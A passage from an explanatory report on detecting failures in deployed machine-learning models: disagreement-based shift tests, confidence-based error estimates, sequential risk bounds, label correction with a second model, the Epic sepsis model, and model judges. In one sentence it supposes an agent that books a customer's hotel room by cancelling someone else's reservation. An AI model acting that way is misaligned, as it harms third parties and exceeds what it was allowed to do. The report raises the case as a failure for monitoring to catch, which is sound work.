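Another approach looks for inputs on which the training data didn't determine the answer. The two email filters that relied on different clues each got 30 of 1,000 test messages wrong, so they must have agreed on at least 940. If they disagree about half of the Portuguese messages, the training data didn't determine how to classify Portuguese mail.

Ginsberg and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to match the deployed model on the original training data and contradict it as often as possible on the new inputs. The training objective gives one extra match on the original data more weight than contradicting the model on every new input. Detectron then repeats the training with fresh data from the original source in place of the new inputs. If the classifiers can contradict the model much more often on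 the new inputs than on the fresh data, Detectron raises an alarm.

Detectron has to train models every time it checks a batch, and it needs the original training data to do so. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patients' records on the machine that runs the monitor. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both requirements. It works in three stages.

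In the first stage, training, D3M replaces the model's last layer with one that produces a probability distribution over the scores for each answer instead of a single set of scores. The deployed prediction for an input xᵢ, written ȳᵢ, is the most probable answer after averaging over that distribution. D3M can also draw from the distribution to produce alternative predictions that are plausible given the training data, without training another model.

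The second stage records how much disagreement is normal. D3M takes a batch of m healthy inputs that it didn't train on and draws K alternative sets of predictions. For each set k, it calculates how often the alternative predictions, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, differ from the deployed ones:

d(k) = (1/m) Σ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ},

where 1{…} is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. It keeps the largest value,

φ = max over k of d(k),

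and repeats the process on many healthy batches to build up a record, Φ. In the experiments, K was 5,000 and Φ contained 1,000 values.

The third stage is monitoring. D3M calculates the same maximum, φ̃, for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if

φ̃ ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of Φ,

where α is the significance level. With α at 10%, the new batch must produce about as much disagreement as the top tenth of healthy batches. The maximum matters because D3M is looking for the plausible alternative that contradicts the model most. Healthy batches go through the same search, so the record allows for how much disagreement a search of 5,000 alternatives will find anyway.

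Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets with shifts that make models less accurate. In Camelyon17, the task is to find cancer in images of lymph node tissue. They trained the model on images from some hospitals, then gave it images from another hospital that stained and scanned its slides differently. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 small photographs collected to resemble the older CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, but many models do slightly worse on it. For the UCI Heart Disease data, they trained the model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then gave it data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California.

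With batches of 50 inputs and a significance level of 10%, the monitors detected these shifts at the following rates. The figure after each ± is the spread between repeated runs.

| Monitor | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | UCI Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |
| Detectron | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.04 |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

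The classifier test did better than every other method on the heart data, where patients differ in obvious ways between hospitals. On CIFAR-10.1 it raised the alarm less often than a monitor that went off at random 10% of the time, because the new photographs look so much like the old ones that 50 of them weren't enough to tell the sets apart. D3M and Detectron did far better there, so a shift that is hard to detect from the inputs can still show up as disagreement.

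D3M's spread of 0.33 on the heart data is a serious weakness because an operator usually sets up a monitor once, and might get one that catches nearly every bad batch or one that misses most of them. Detection improves with batch size. D3M detected only 38% of the shifted batches of 10 heart patients, but at least 99% of the shifted batches of 200 inputs on all three datasets.

These rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how often it detected these same shifts, and they counted only runs that kept false alarms on healthy data below 10%. An operator can check the false alarm rate in advance but can't tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened.

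### Harmless and harmful shifts in hospital data

The strongest reason to prefer D3M to an ordinary shift test would be that it ignores harmless changes. The three public datasets can't be used to test this because all their shifts are harmful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues therefore also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days.

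In the first test, the model was trained on patients from before 2018 and run on data from each later half-year up to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, so a good monitor should have raised no alarms. D3M rarely did, and it raised fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with.

Then they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. In the younger group, 0.82% died within 14 days, compared with 7.82% in the older group. The model's performance fell sharply as the share of older patients grew. D3M and every other method detected the change, which is unsurprising for such a big shift. The evidence that D3M can tell harmful changes from harmless ones therefore comes mainly from the comparison over time, in one set of hospitals.

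D3M also doesn't let users set a performance standard. In D3M, deterioration means any rise in the error rate above its level in training, even a rise from 3% to 3.1%, which few companies would call a failure. More disagreement tends to go with more errors, but a hospital that can accept an error rate of 5% and not 8% can't enter those numbers into D3M.

### What disagreement can miss

When two spam filters disagree about a message, one of them must be wrong, but it may be the alternative rather than the deployed one. The proof that connects disagreement to real deterioration in D3M assumes that the correct answer to each input is the same in training and deployment, so it doesn't cover concept shift. D3M can't detect the new visa requirement, because the questions, the model's answers and the plausible alternatives are all the same as before.

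The theory behind D3M also predicts that it will miss some harmful shifts even without concept shift. If the plausible alternative models already disagree with the deployed model as much on healthy data as on the new data, the detection rate is little higher than the false alarm rate, however large the batch. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives can match its accuracy on healthy data while disagreeing with its predictions there.

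A similar problem arises when a model is confidently wrong. D3M draws its alternatives from the model's probabilities, so if the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, nearly all the alternatives will give that answer too.

CALD, D3M's successor for another type of model, has some of the same gaps between theory and practice. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for models that have already trained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives such a model a table of labelled examples along with the new cases, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. CALD briefly adjusts the model's final part so that the model contradicts its original predictions on the new cases while staying correct on a fixed set of labelled examples.

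CALD raises an alarm if the model does unusually *well* on those examples. On familiar cases, the two goals conflict because the adjustments that make the model contradict itself also spoil its correct answers. They conflict less on unfamiliar cases. In the reported experiments, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods on harmful shifts across 14 datasets, and gave the best balance between avoiding alarms on harmless shifts and catching harmful ones.

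CALD's proof that the signal separates old data from new applies only to very large shifts, and the proof's condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. They still found the expected conflict between the two goals on nine of the ten. CALD also limits false alarms to α + 1/(K + 1), where K is now the number of healthy batches in its record. That limit covers batches from an unchanged distribution, and it doesn't apply to the main results because the researchers used known shifts to choose a setting. Rahul Krishnan of the University of Toronto worked on Detectron, D3M and CALD, so much of the evidence for this family of methods comes from one group of collaborators.

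With language models, disagreement can be measured with less computation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model, aiming to catch errors that the first model makes with high confidence. This should help when the two models have different weaknesses, but if both learned the old visa rules, the second will assign the outdated answer a high probability. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under a shift while the predictions are consistently wrong.

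### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Disagreement can warn of failure, but an operator with a performance standard needs an error rate to compare with that standard. Many methods estimate the error rate from the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, and calculating that average requires no labels.

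Neural networks are usually overconfident, so the raw average makes them look better than they are. Garg and colleagues propose a correction called *average thresholded confidence*. It uses old labelled data to find a threshold t such that the share of examples with confidence below t equals the model's error rate. The estimated error rate on m new inputs is then

(1/m) Σ 1{s(xᵢ) < t},

where s(xᵢ) is the model's confidence on input xᵢ.

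The email filter got 30 of its 1,000 test messages wrong. If its confidence was below 0.8 on 30 of the 1,000, the company sets t at 0.8. These needn't be the 30 messages it got wrong, because the method matches only the totals. If 120 of the next 1,000 messages fall below 0.8, the company estimates that the error rate has risen from 3% to 12%. In tests on many image and text datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

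A single threshold works badly when some answers are rare. Models that have seen few examples of a rare disease tend to mistake it for a common one, and the same confidence score implies a different chance of being right for each. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore set the correction separately for each answer and combine several measures of confidence. They tested the resulting tool, MOVAL, in 6,572 settings, most of them with medical scans.

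For classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.09 percentage points on average, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. That is good enough to detect a fall from 97% to 88%, but not to check whether a service is meeting a 98% standard. Its estimates were off by about 16 points for sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model finds) and about 24 for precision (the share of its positive results that are correct). A hospital worried about missed tumours cares more about sensitivity than accuracy. For a model trained on ten unequally common categories and tested only on the two rarest, estimates of accuracy were off by 21.7 points even with separate corrections.

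All these estimates assume that confidence relates to correctness in the same way in the new data as in the old. Li and colleagues expect this to hold reasonably well when a hospital changes its scanner. They advise users to make sure that the patients are similar and that doctors still label cases the same way, and say that no guarantee is possible under an arbitrary shift. The relation can stay the same when the inputs change, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) derives the exact condition under which it does. But checking whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy requires labels.

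*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how badly the assumption can fail. It tests a small classifier that judges whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data, but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the classifier was right 14% of the time with its original threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen for the new data. Its scores still contained the information needed to make the judgement, but finding the right threshold required labels.

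Some code-writing language models have uninformative confidence even without a distribution shift. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) measures how often a correct result gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen3-Coder scored 0.64 to 0.67 and gpt-oss scored 0.54 to 0.57. Classifiers that read the models' internal states scored 0.69 to 0.83, but they need labelled examples for training. The gpt-oss classifiers' scores fell by 0.07 to 0.12 when the programming language changed.

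Some methods replace the assumption about confidence with one about the mix of labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a radar detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. Most of its estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error rate, even as the detector's predictions drifted away from that mix. This accuracy makes sense if the real mix of objects stayed roughly the same. If the mix of objects in front of the radar changes, the method may count that change as detector error.

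An operator can choose between these assumptions from what it knows about its system. A hospital that has just replaced a scanner has good reason to think that the diseases are the same and only the pictures have changed. The travel agency has no such reason, because governments often change their visa rules, so it should check the rules directly rather than wait for a pattern in its customers' questions. Where the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed, Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the new data. An alarm based on unlabelled data is a good reason to do this, but the agency should also label some conversations when there has been no alarm, because a change in the visa rules wouldn't cause one.

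## How can a small number of checked outputs show that a model is failing?

When the travel agency labels a sample of conversations, it has to decide whether the missed warnings reveal a real decline. Suppose staff check 100 conversations in which the traveller needed an entry warning and find that the assistant missed four. The agency's standard allows 2%, but an assistant that misses 2% on average would still miss four or more in about one in seven such samples, so the agency can't be sure that anything is wrong. It needs a precise definition of failure and a rule for how much evidence justifies an alarm.

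### A limit on the running average

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, supply both. They start from R₀, the model's risk on the data it was built for, and follow its *running risk* after deployment:

R̄ₜ = (1/t) Σ Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the expected loss on the i-th case and the sum runs over the first t cases. The model has failed if at any time

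R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses. Any shift that keeps the running risk below this limit counts as harmless.

The agency expresses its judgement about what matters through the tolerance and the loss function. If the assistant missed 1% of warnings in testing and the agency sets the tolerance ε at one percentage point, the limit is 2%, which is the agency's standard. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%, or one that is proportional to the initial risk. The loss function can give some mistakes more weight than others, so the agency could count a missed warning as ten times worse than a false one. The only restriction is that the loss must have a maximum, because otherwise a very rare and enormous loss could outweigh everything else, and no sample could rule it out.

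An average over the model's whole history responds slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the assistant misses 1% of warnings in its first 10,000 relevant conversations and then starts to miss 6%. The running risk passes 2% only after another 2,500 conversations, in which about 150 travellers get no warning. The assistant is plainly failing during those conversations, but it does not meet this definition of failure until after them.

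### Why repeated tests mislead

The limit applies to the true running risk, which the agency can only estimate. An obvious approach is to check a new sample every week and run an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level. If the assistant stays exactly at the limit all year, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in 52 independent tests is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, though more slowly when each test uses all the data collected so far instead of a new sample, because the tests then share data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The error rate kept to 10% when they looked at each dataset once, but when they recalculated the bound as data arrived, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly exceeded 10%.

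The agency could make each test stricter. Dividing the 5% chance of a false alarm among 52 weeks keeps the total for the year at 5%, but it makes real failures harder to detect. With 300 checks a week and a 2% limit, an ordinary test triggers an alarm at 11 misses, and the stricter one at 16. If the miss rate doubled to 4%, the ordinary test would have about a 66% chance of detecting it in a given week, and the stricter one about 15%. Each weekly test also leaves out the results from earlier weeks.

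### Bounds that hold at every check

A better solution is a bound that stays valid however often the agency looks at it. Some of these bounds come from an argument about gambling. Imagine that the agency starts with one dollar of play money and uses each checked conversation to bet that the assistant misses more than 2% of warnings. A correct warning multiplies the money by 0.9, and a missed one multiplies it by 5.9. If the true miss rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

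0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 5.9 = 1,

so the bets are fair. At any lower rate they lose money on average. A result called Ville's inequality shows that someone who makes only fair or losing bets, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. The agency can therefore raise an alarm as soon as it has 20 dollars, and its chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%.

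If the true miss rate is 10%, the agency will typically reach 20 dollars after about 40 checks. If it is 4%, the same bets are too aggressive and usually lose money. Gentler bets, which double the money after a miss and multiply it by about 0.98 otherwise, would take roughly 380 checks to reach 20 dollars. A small rise in the failure rate therefore takes far more checks to detect than a large one.

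Playing the same game against every possible miss rate gives a lower bound, Lₜ, which is the lowest rate that the bets have not yet ruled out. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where U₀ is an upper bound on the initial risk, calculated once from labelled test data. If U₀ has probability δ₀ of being too low and Lₜ has probability δ₁ of ever being too high, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₀ + δ₁. Betting bounds assume that the average loss stays the same from case to case. When it may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound that covers the running risk even as the data keeps changing.

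Using U₀ makes the real tolerance larger than the chosen one. In one of the paper's simulations, a test set of 1,000 cases put U₀ about 2.5 points above the measured risk, so a tolerance of five points became about 7.5. The same increase would more than triple the travel agency's tolerance of one point. The agency would do better to compare Lₜ with its fixed limit of 2%.

The rule ignores harmless changes, at least in small experiments. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, set the tolerance at 10%, and fed it distorted digits in batches of 50. Some distortions did no serious damage and raised no alarm. Shifting the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently pushed the risk over the limit, although to a person it was arguably the mildest.

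To detect a sudden decline after a long good period sooner, an operator can start a new test every week and raise an alarm if any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first one is at least 1/0.05 = 20 weeks. Lowering the 5% to 0.5% extends this to at least 200 weeks, but each test needs more evidence to raise an alarm.

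### How many conversations should the agency check?

For a sample that the agency examines only once, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of checks. At 95% confidence, 1,000 checks leave a margin of about 3.9 percentage points, and a margin of three points takes about 1,660. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

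| Checks | Hoeffding margin, in percentage points | Upper limit on the failure rate if no check finds a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 7.1 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.3% |
| 1,660 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

The last column comes from a more direct calculation. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean checks, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

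Hoeffding's margin is much wider because it allows for any failure rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. If staff find 20 misses in 1,000 checks, Hoeffding's upper limit is 5.9%, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives about 2.9%. An operator whose model rarely fails should use the exact calculation or a bound that adapts to how much the losses vary. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the adaptive bounds detect harmful shifts much earlier than Hoeffding's.

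The result also depends on whether the agency requires proof that the assistant meets the standard or acts only on proof that it fails. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 2% of warnings, the agency would need 149 checks without a single miss. An assistant that misses only 1%, half the limit, would manage this about 22% of the time. Requiring such proof would therefore leave many good assistants unconfirmed, while an agency that acted only on proof of failure would miss many bad ones. With 149 checks, the agency often couldn't prove either that an assistant meets the standard or that it fails.

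These figures hold only if the sample is random. Of the assistant's 50,000 monthly conversations, 10,000 involve a traveller who needs a warning, and staff have to find them without relying on the assistant. If they searched for conversations in which it mentioned a visa, they would miss the ones in which it should have mentioned one but didn't.

A few dozen checks can reveal a serious failure in a small group if the agency knows to sample that group separately. Travellers with refugee documents account for 4% of the relevant conversations, so a random sample of 300 would include only about 12 of them. If the agency instead checks 40 of their conversations and treats four or more misses as an alarm, it will detect a 25% miss rate more than 99% of the time. If the true rate were 2%, it would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

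### Adding a second model's labels

Staff time limits how many conversations the agency can check, but a second model could label thousands. Its labels will contain mistakes, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct for them. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

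(average loss on N unchecked cases, using the second model's labels) + (average loss on n checked cases, using true labels) − (average loss on the same n cases, using the second model's labels).

Suppose the second model reviews 9,500 relevant conversations and flags missed warnings in 3.2% of them. Staff check another 500 and find missed warnings in 20 (4%), while the second model flags 15 of the same 500 (3%). The second model undercounted by one percentage point in this sample, so the corrected estimate of the miss rate is 3.2% + 4% − 3% = 4.2%.

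If the checked conversations are a random sample, the second model's bias cancels on average, however bad its labels are. Good labels make the corrected estimate more precise. Suppose 14 of the 15 misses the second model reported were real. The typical error of the corrected estimate is then about 0.56 points, compared with 0.88 for an estimate from the 500 checks alone. Staff would have to check about 1,240 conversations to be as precise without the second model.

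A poor second model can add more noise than it removes. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both of its terms by a weight, η, which they adjust according to how well the second model's labels have recently matched the true ones. The weight must depend only on past data, since choosing it with the current labels could reintroduce the bias. They then use the corrected estimates in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with bounds that also hold at every time.

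One test of the method used a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering questions from several benchmarks. Each step included one true label and 15 unlabelled answers. Questions too hard for the model were added from step 200, and its running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone did so at about step 530. In a second test, on increasingly noisy photographs, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760 and true labels alone at about step 800, while a method with no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

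The second model shortened the delay between the risk crossing the limit and the alarm by 12% in the language test and 20% in the image test. Using a stronger model, GPT-4.1, to label the answers in the language test brought the alarm at about step 450 and cut the delay by roughly a third. Later models may shorten it further, though how far one can trust a language model's grading is a separate problem.

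Whether such delays are acceptable depends on how fast cases arrive and how much harm each failure does. The 220 steps between the crossing and the alarm in the language test contained 3,520 answers. The travel agency has that many relevant conversations in about 11 days, and if the assistant missed 6% of warnings, about 210 travellers would go without one. A hospital model that handles one patient an hour would take almost five months to handle as many cases. The agency might accept 11 days for visa warnings if it also runs its weekly test trips, but a monitor this slow is not reliable enough for catching suggestions that could kill somebody.

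The delays are also longer than they look. The hard questions began at step 200, so users would have been getting worse answers for 300 steps before the alarm, not 220. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An operator who wanted to limit that chance to 5% would have to wait longer, label more cases at each step, or accept a larger tolerance.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends the same kind of test to data without true labels, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it relies on assumptions about the model's calibration.

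### Labels that arrive late

The travel agency can look up the visa rules on the day of a conversation. But many models predict something that hasn't happened yet, so the operator has to wait for the label. For the mortality model that Nguyen and colleagues monitored, the wait is 14 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can process labels that arrive late and in batches without losing its guarantee, but each day of waiting delays any alarm by a day.

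Late labels can also arrive in a misleading order. A hospital learns of a death when it happens, but it can't record that a patient survived the 14 days until they are over. If it passed each label to the monitor on arrival, all the labels for patients from the past two weeks would be deaths. It should hold back the labels for each day's patients until it has all of them.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for replacing manual reviews and coarse averages in hospitals with formal hypothesis tests, though it acknowledges that the labels needed to measure performance are often late, expensive or missing. A hospital that ran such tests every month would still have to correct for repeated testing, which makes a false alarm more likely.

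Substitute labels can arrive sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published research, describes a system for monitoring models that read medical scans. The system uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, then compares them with the scan model's predictions. When the two differ, local clinical staff can inspect the case. The review warns that the extracted labels can also be wrong. Hand-checking a random sample of the reports, as Zhang and colleagues do, would show how often this happens.

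### The Epic sepsis model

The evaluation of a model can depend heavily on what counts as the label and when the prediction was made. One example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high score triggers an alert.

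In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations and measured an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. Part of the disagreement was about which patients to label as having sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients.

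In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then asked whether clinicians learned anything new from the model. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

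| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The three rows describe the same model and patients, but the model looks useful in the first row and no better than guessing in the third. Some of the drop may occur because the model has less data earlier in a patient's stay. Even so, a hospital that buys the model for early warning should care most about the third row, because an alert that comes after antibiotics are started is too late to prompt their use. A monitor that used all the predictions could have reported excellent performance indefinitely.

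Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, a large improvement on the first version. But at a threshold that catches 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and that threshold ranged from 14 to 37 between health systems. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

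The alerts may also have affected these results. The study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert led a clinician to order them, it could have made the patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis, and so made the model look more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

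### When predictions change the outcome

Alerts can also make a good model look bad. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to an alert with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure does not fall dangerously low, and the prediction is recorded as a mistake.

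Suppose such a model flags 120 of 1,000 patients, and treatment then prevents half of the cases that the model correctly predicted.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | If treatment prevents half the predicted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 120 flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| Cases among the other 880 | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts that look correct | 67% | 33% |
| Share of cases that the model flagged | 80% | 67% |

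The model is equally good in both columns. Checking more patients wouldn't help, because the labels record what happened after treatment, and a larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the hospital switched the model off because of this apparent decline, 40 more patients in every 1,000 would suffer a preventable crisis.

The opposite can happen when a prediction leads clinicians to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, its prediction for similar patients falls to 0%. The predictions would appear more and more accurate, so an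 alarm based on these labels wouldn't go off.

For models that prevent what they predict, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. The share of alerts that would have been correct without treatment is

observed share − C / P(alert),

where C is the change in the overall rate of the event that the model brought about. In the example, C is −4 percentage points and 12% of patients are flagged, so the corrected share is 33% + 4/12, which gives back the original 67%. In their simulations, the observed share of correct alerts was about 65% too low when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 points, and the correction recovered the true value.

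The hard part is finding C, because the hospital can't observe how many crises it prevented. It has to estimate how well the treatment works from records of patients who did and didn't receive it. That estimate will be wrong if clinicians chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, and no test on the same data can rule this out. The method also assumes one prediction per patient and that the model affects care only through its alerts. If alerts are the model's only effect on care, the 20 cases among the 880 unflagged patients need no correction, so a hospital can at least track how often patients without an alert have a crisis.

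Withholding some alerts at random avoids most of these assumptions. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive how many cases an experiment needs to show that predictions change outcomes. If the event occurs at rate a with one prediction and rate b with the other, each group needs at least about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases at the 5% level. They assign the predictions themselves at random, but the same calculation applies to showing or hiding alerts. For rates of 10% and 9%, N is about 6,600. For the 67% and 33% in the example, it is only about 17. At exactly that size the experiment would detect the difference about half the time, so a hospital would want roughly twice as many.

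Large treatment benefits are the easiest to detect, but experiments that withhold the treatment then do the most harm. If the hospital hid the alerts for 17 flagged patients, about six would suffer a crisis that treatment would have prevented. Ansari and colleagues think that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on a model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that assign the model to whole wards or hospitals, but these can take years, and the patients and treatments may have changed by then.

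Unaltered labels are easier to collect before launch, when a hospital can calculate the scores without showing them to anyone. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that testing both versions of Epic's model silently would have been ideal, but they couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

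## How are failures detected when outputs are open-ended text or actions?

A prediction of sepsis is eventually right or wrong, even if treatment hides which. An itinerary for a week in China is harder to grade because it may contain 40 statements, of which 38 are true, one gives an old ticket price and one sends the customer to a closed mountain road. Two good itineraries may not share a single sentence, so a program can't compare the answer with a stored correct one. With agents, which act by calling other programs, a good result can also follow from a bad step. An agent that gets a customer the right hotel room by cancelling someone else's reservation has failed, even if the customer is happy.

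A single error rate for a system that produces open-ended text or actions depends on which faults count, how serious each one is, and whether the operator calculates the rate per statement, action or conversation. Several monitors that detect different kinds of failure are usually more informative.

### Checks of individual requirements

One approach is to turn each requirement into a yes-or-no question. Yang and colleagues did this in their study of prompts, using scripts to check some requirements and a *model judge*, a language model that grades outputs, to check the rest. A script can detect forbidden characters in a product description, but not every possible wording of a visa warning.

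The travel agency's visa check could combine a script with a model judge. A model extracts the traveller's nationality and destination from the conversation, a script looks up whether they need a visa, and the judge decides whether the assistant told them. The judge then doesn't rely on visa rules learned in training, which may be as outdated as the assistant's. The judge's instructions also have to cover borderline cases, such as whether "check entry rules before you travel" counts as a warning.

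The agency then needs to compare the judge's verdicts with those of its staff. The percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 conversations lack a warning, a judge that approves all 1,000 agrees with the staff 98% of the time without finding a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party gives each verdict. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

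*BiasTrace* (2026) shows how developers can use kappa to decide which checks to keep. The project labels behaviours in models' written reasoning, such as assumptions about a social group. Two people labelled about 100 pieces of reasoning. The researchers used 21 to choose a judge and its instructions, and kept the rest for a final test. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.84 for some labels but only 0.30 to 0.46 for others, and the researchers dropped two labels that scored below 0.3.

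People also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether models' responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76).

Even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms. Suppose the assistant misses 200 warnings in 10,000 relevant conversations, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the warning is there. It will flag 190 of the real misses, but also 490 conversations with a correct warning, so 72% of its flags will be false. The agency can use a sample of staff labels to correct its estimate of the overall miss rate, but staff still have to read the flagged conversations to find out which customers to contact.

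Developers have to rerun checks after each change to the prompt or model, and revise them as they go out of date. Yang and colleagues warn that if a judge gives inconsistent verdicts or often disagrees with people, the requirement may be ambiguous and need rewriting. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites changes in people's expectations over time as another reason to keep them involved.

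The cost depends on how many checks need a model. Running twenty model-based checks on each of the agency's 50,000 monthly conversations would take a million model calls a month. Yang and colleagues' experiments took more than 1.5 million. An operator can save money by using scripts where possible and checking only a sample, but a check that must block bad answers has to run on every answer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite an Anthropic finding that real-time classifiers for policy violations can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model.

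### Judges of overall quality

A model judge can also work without a list of requirements. It scores an answer to a request or picks the better of two answers. This could in principle catch problems that nobody listed.

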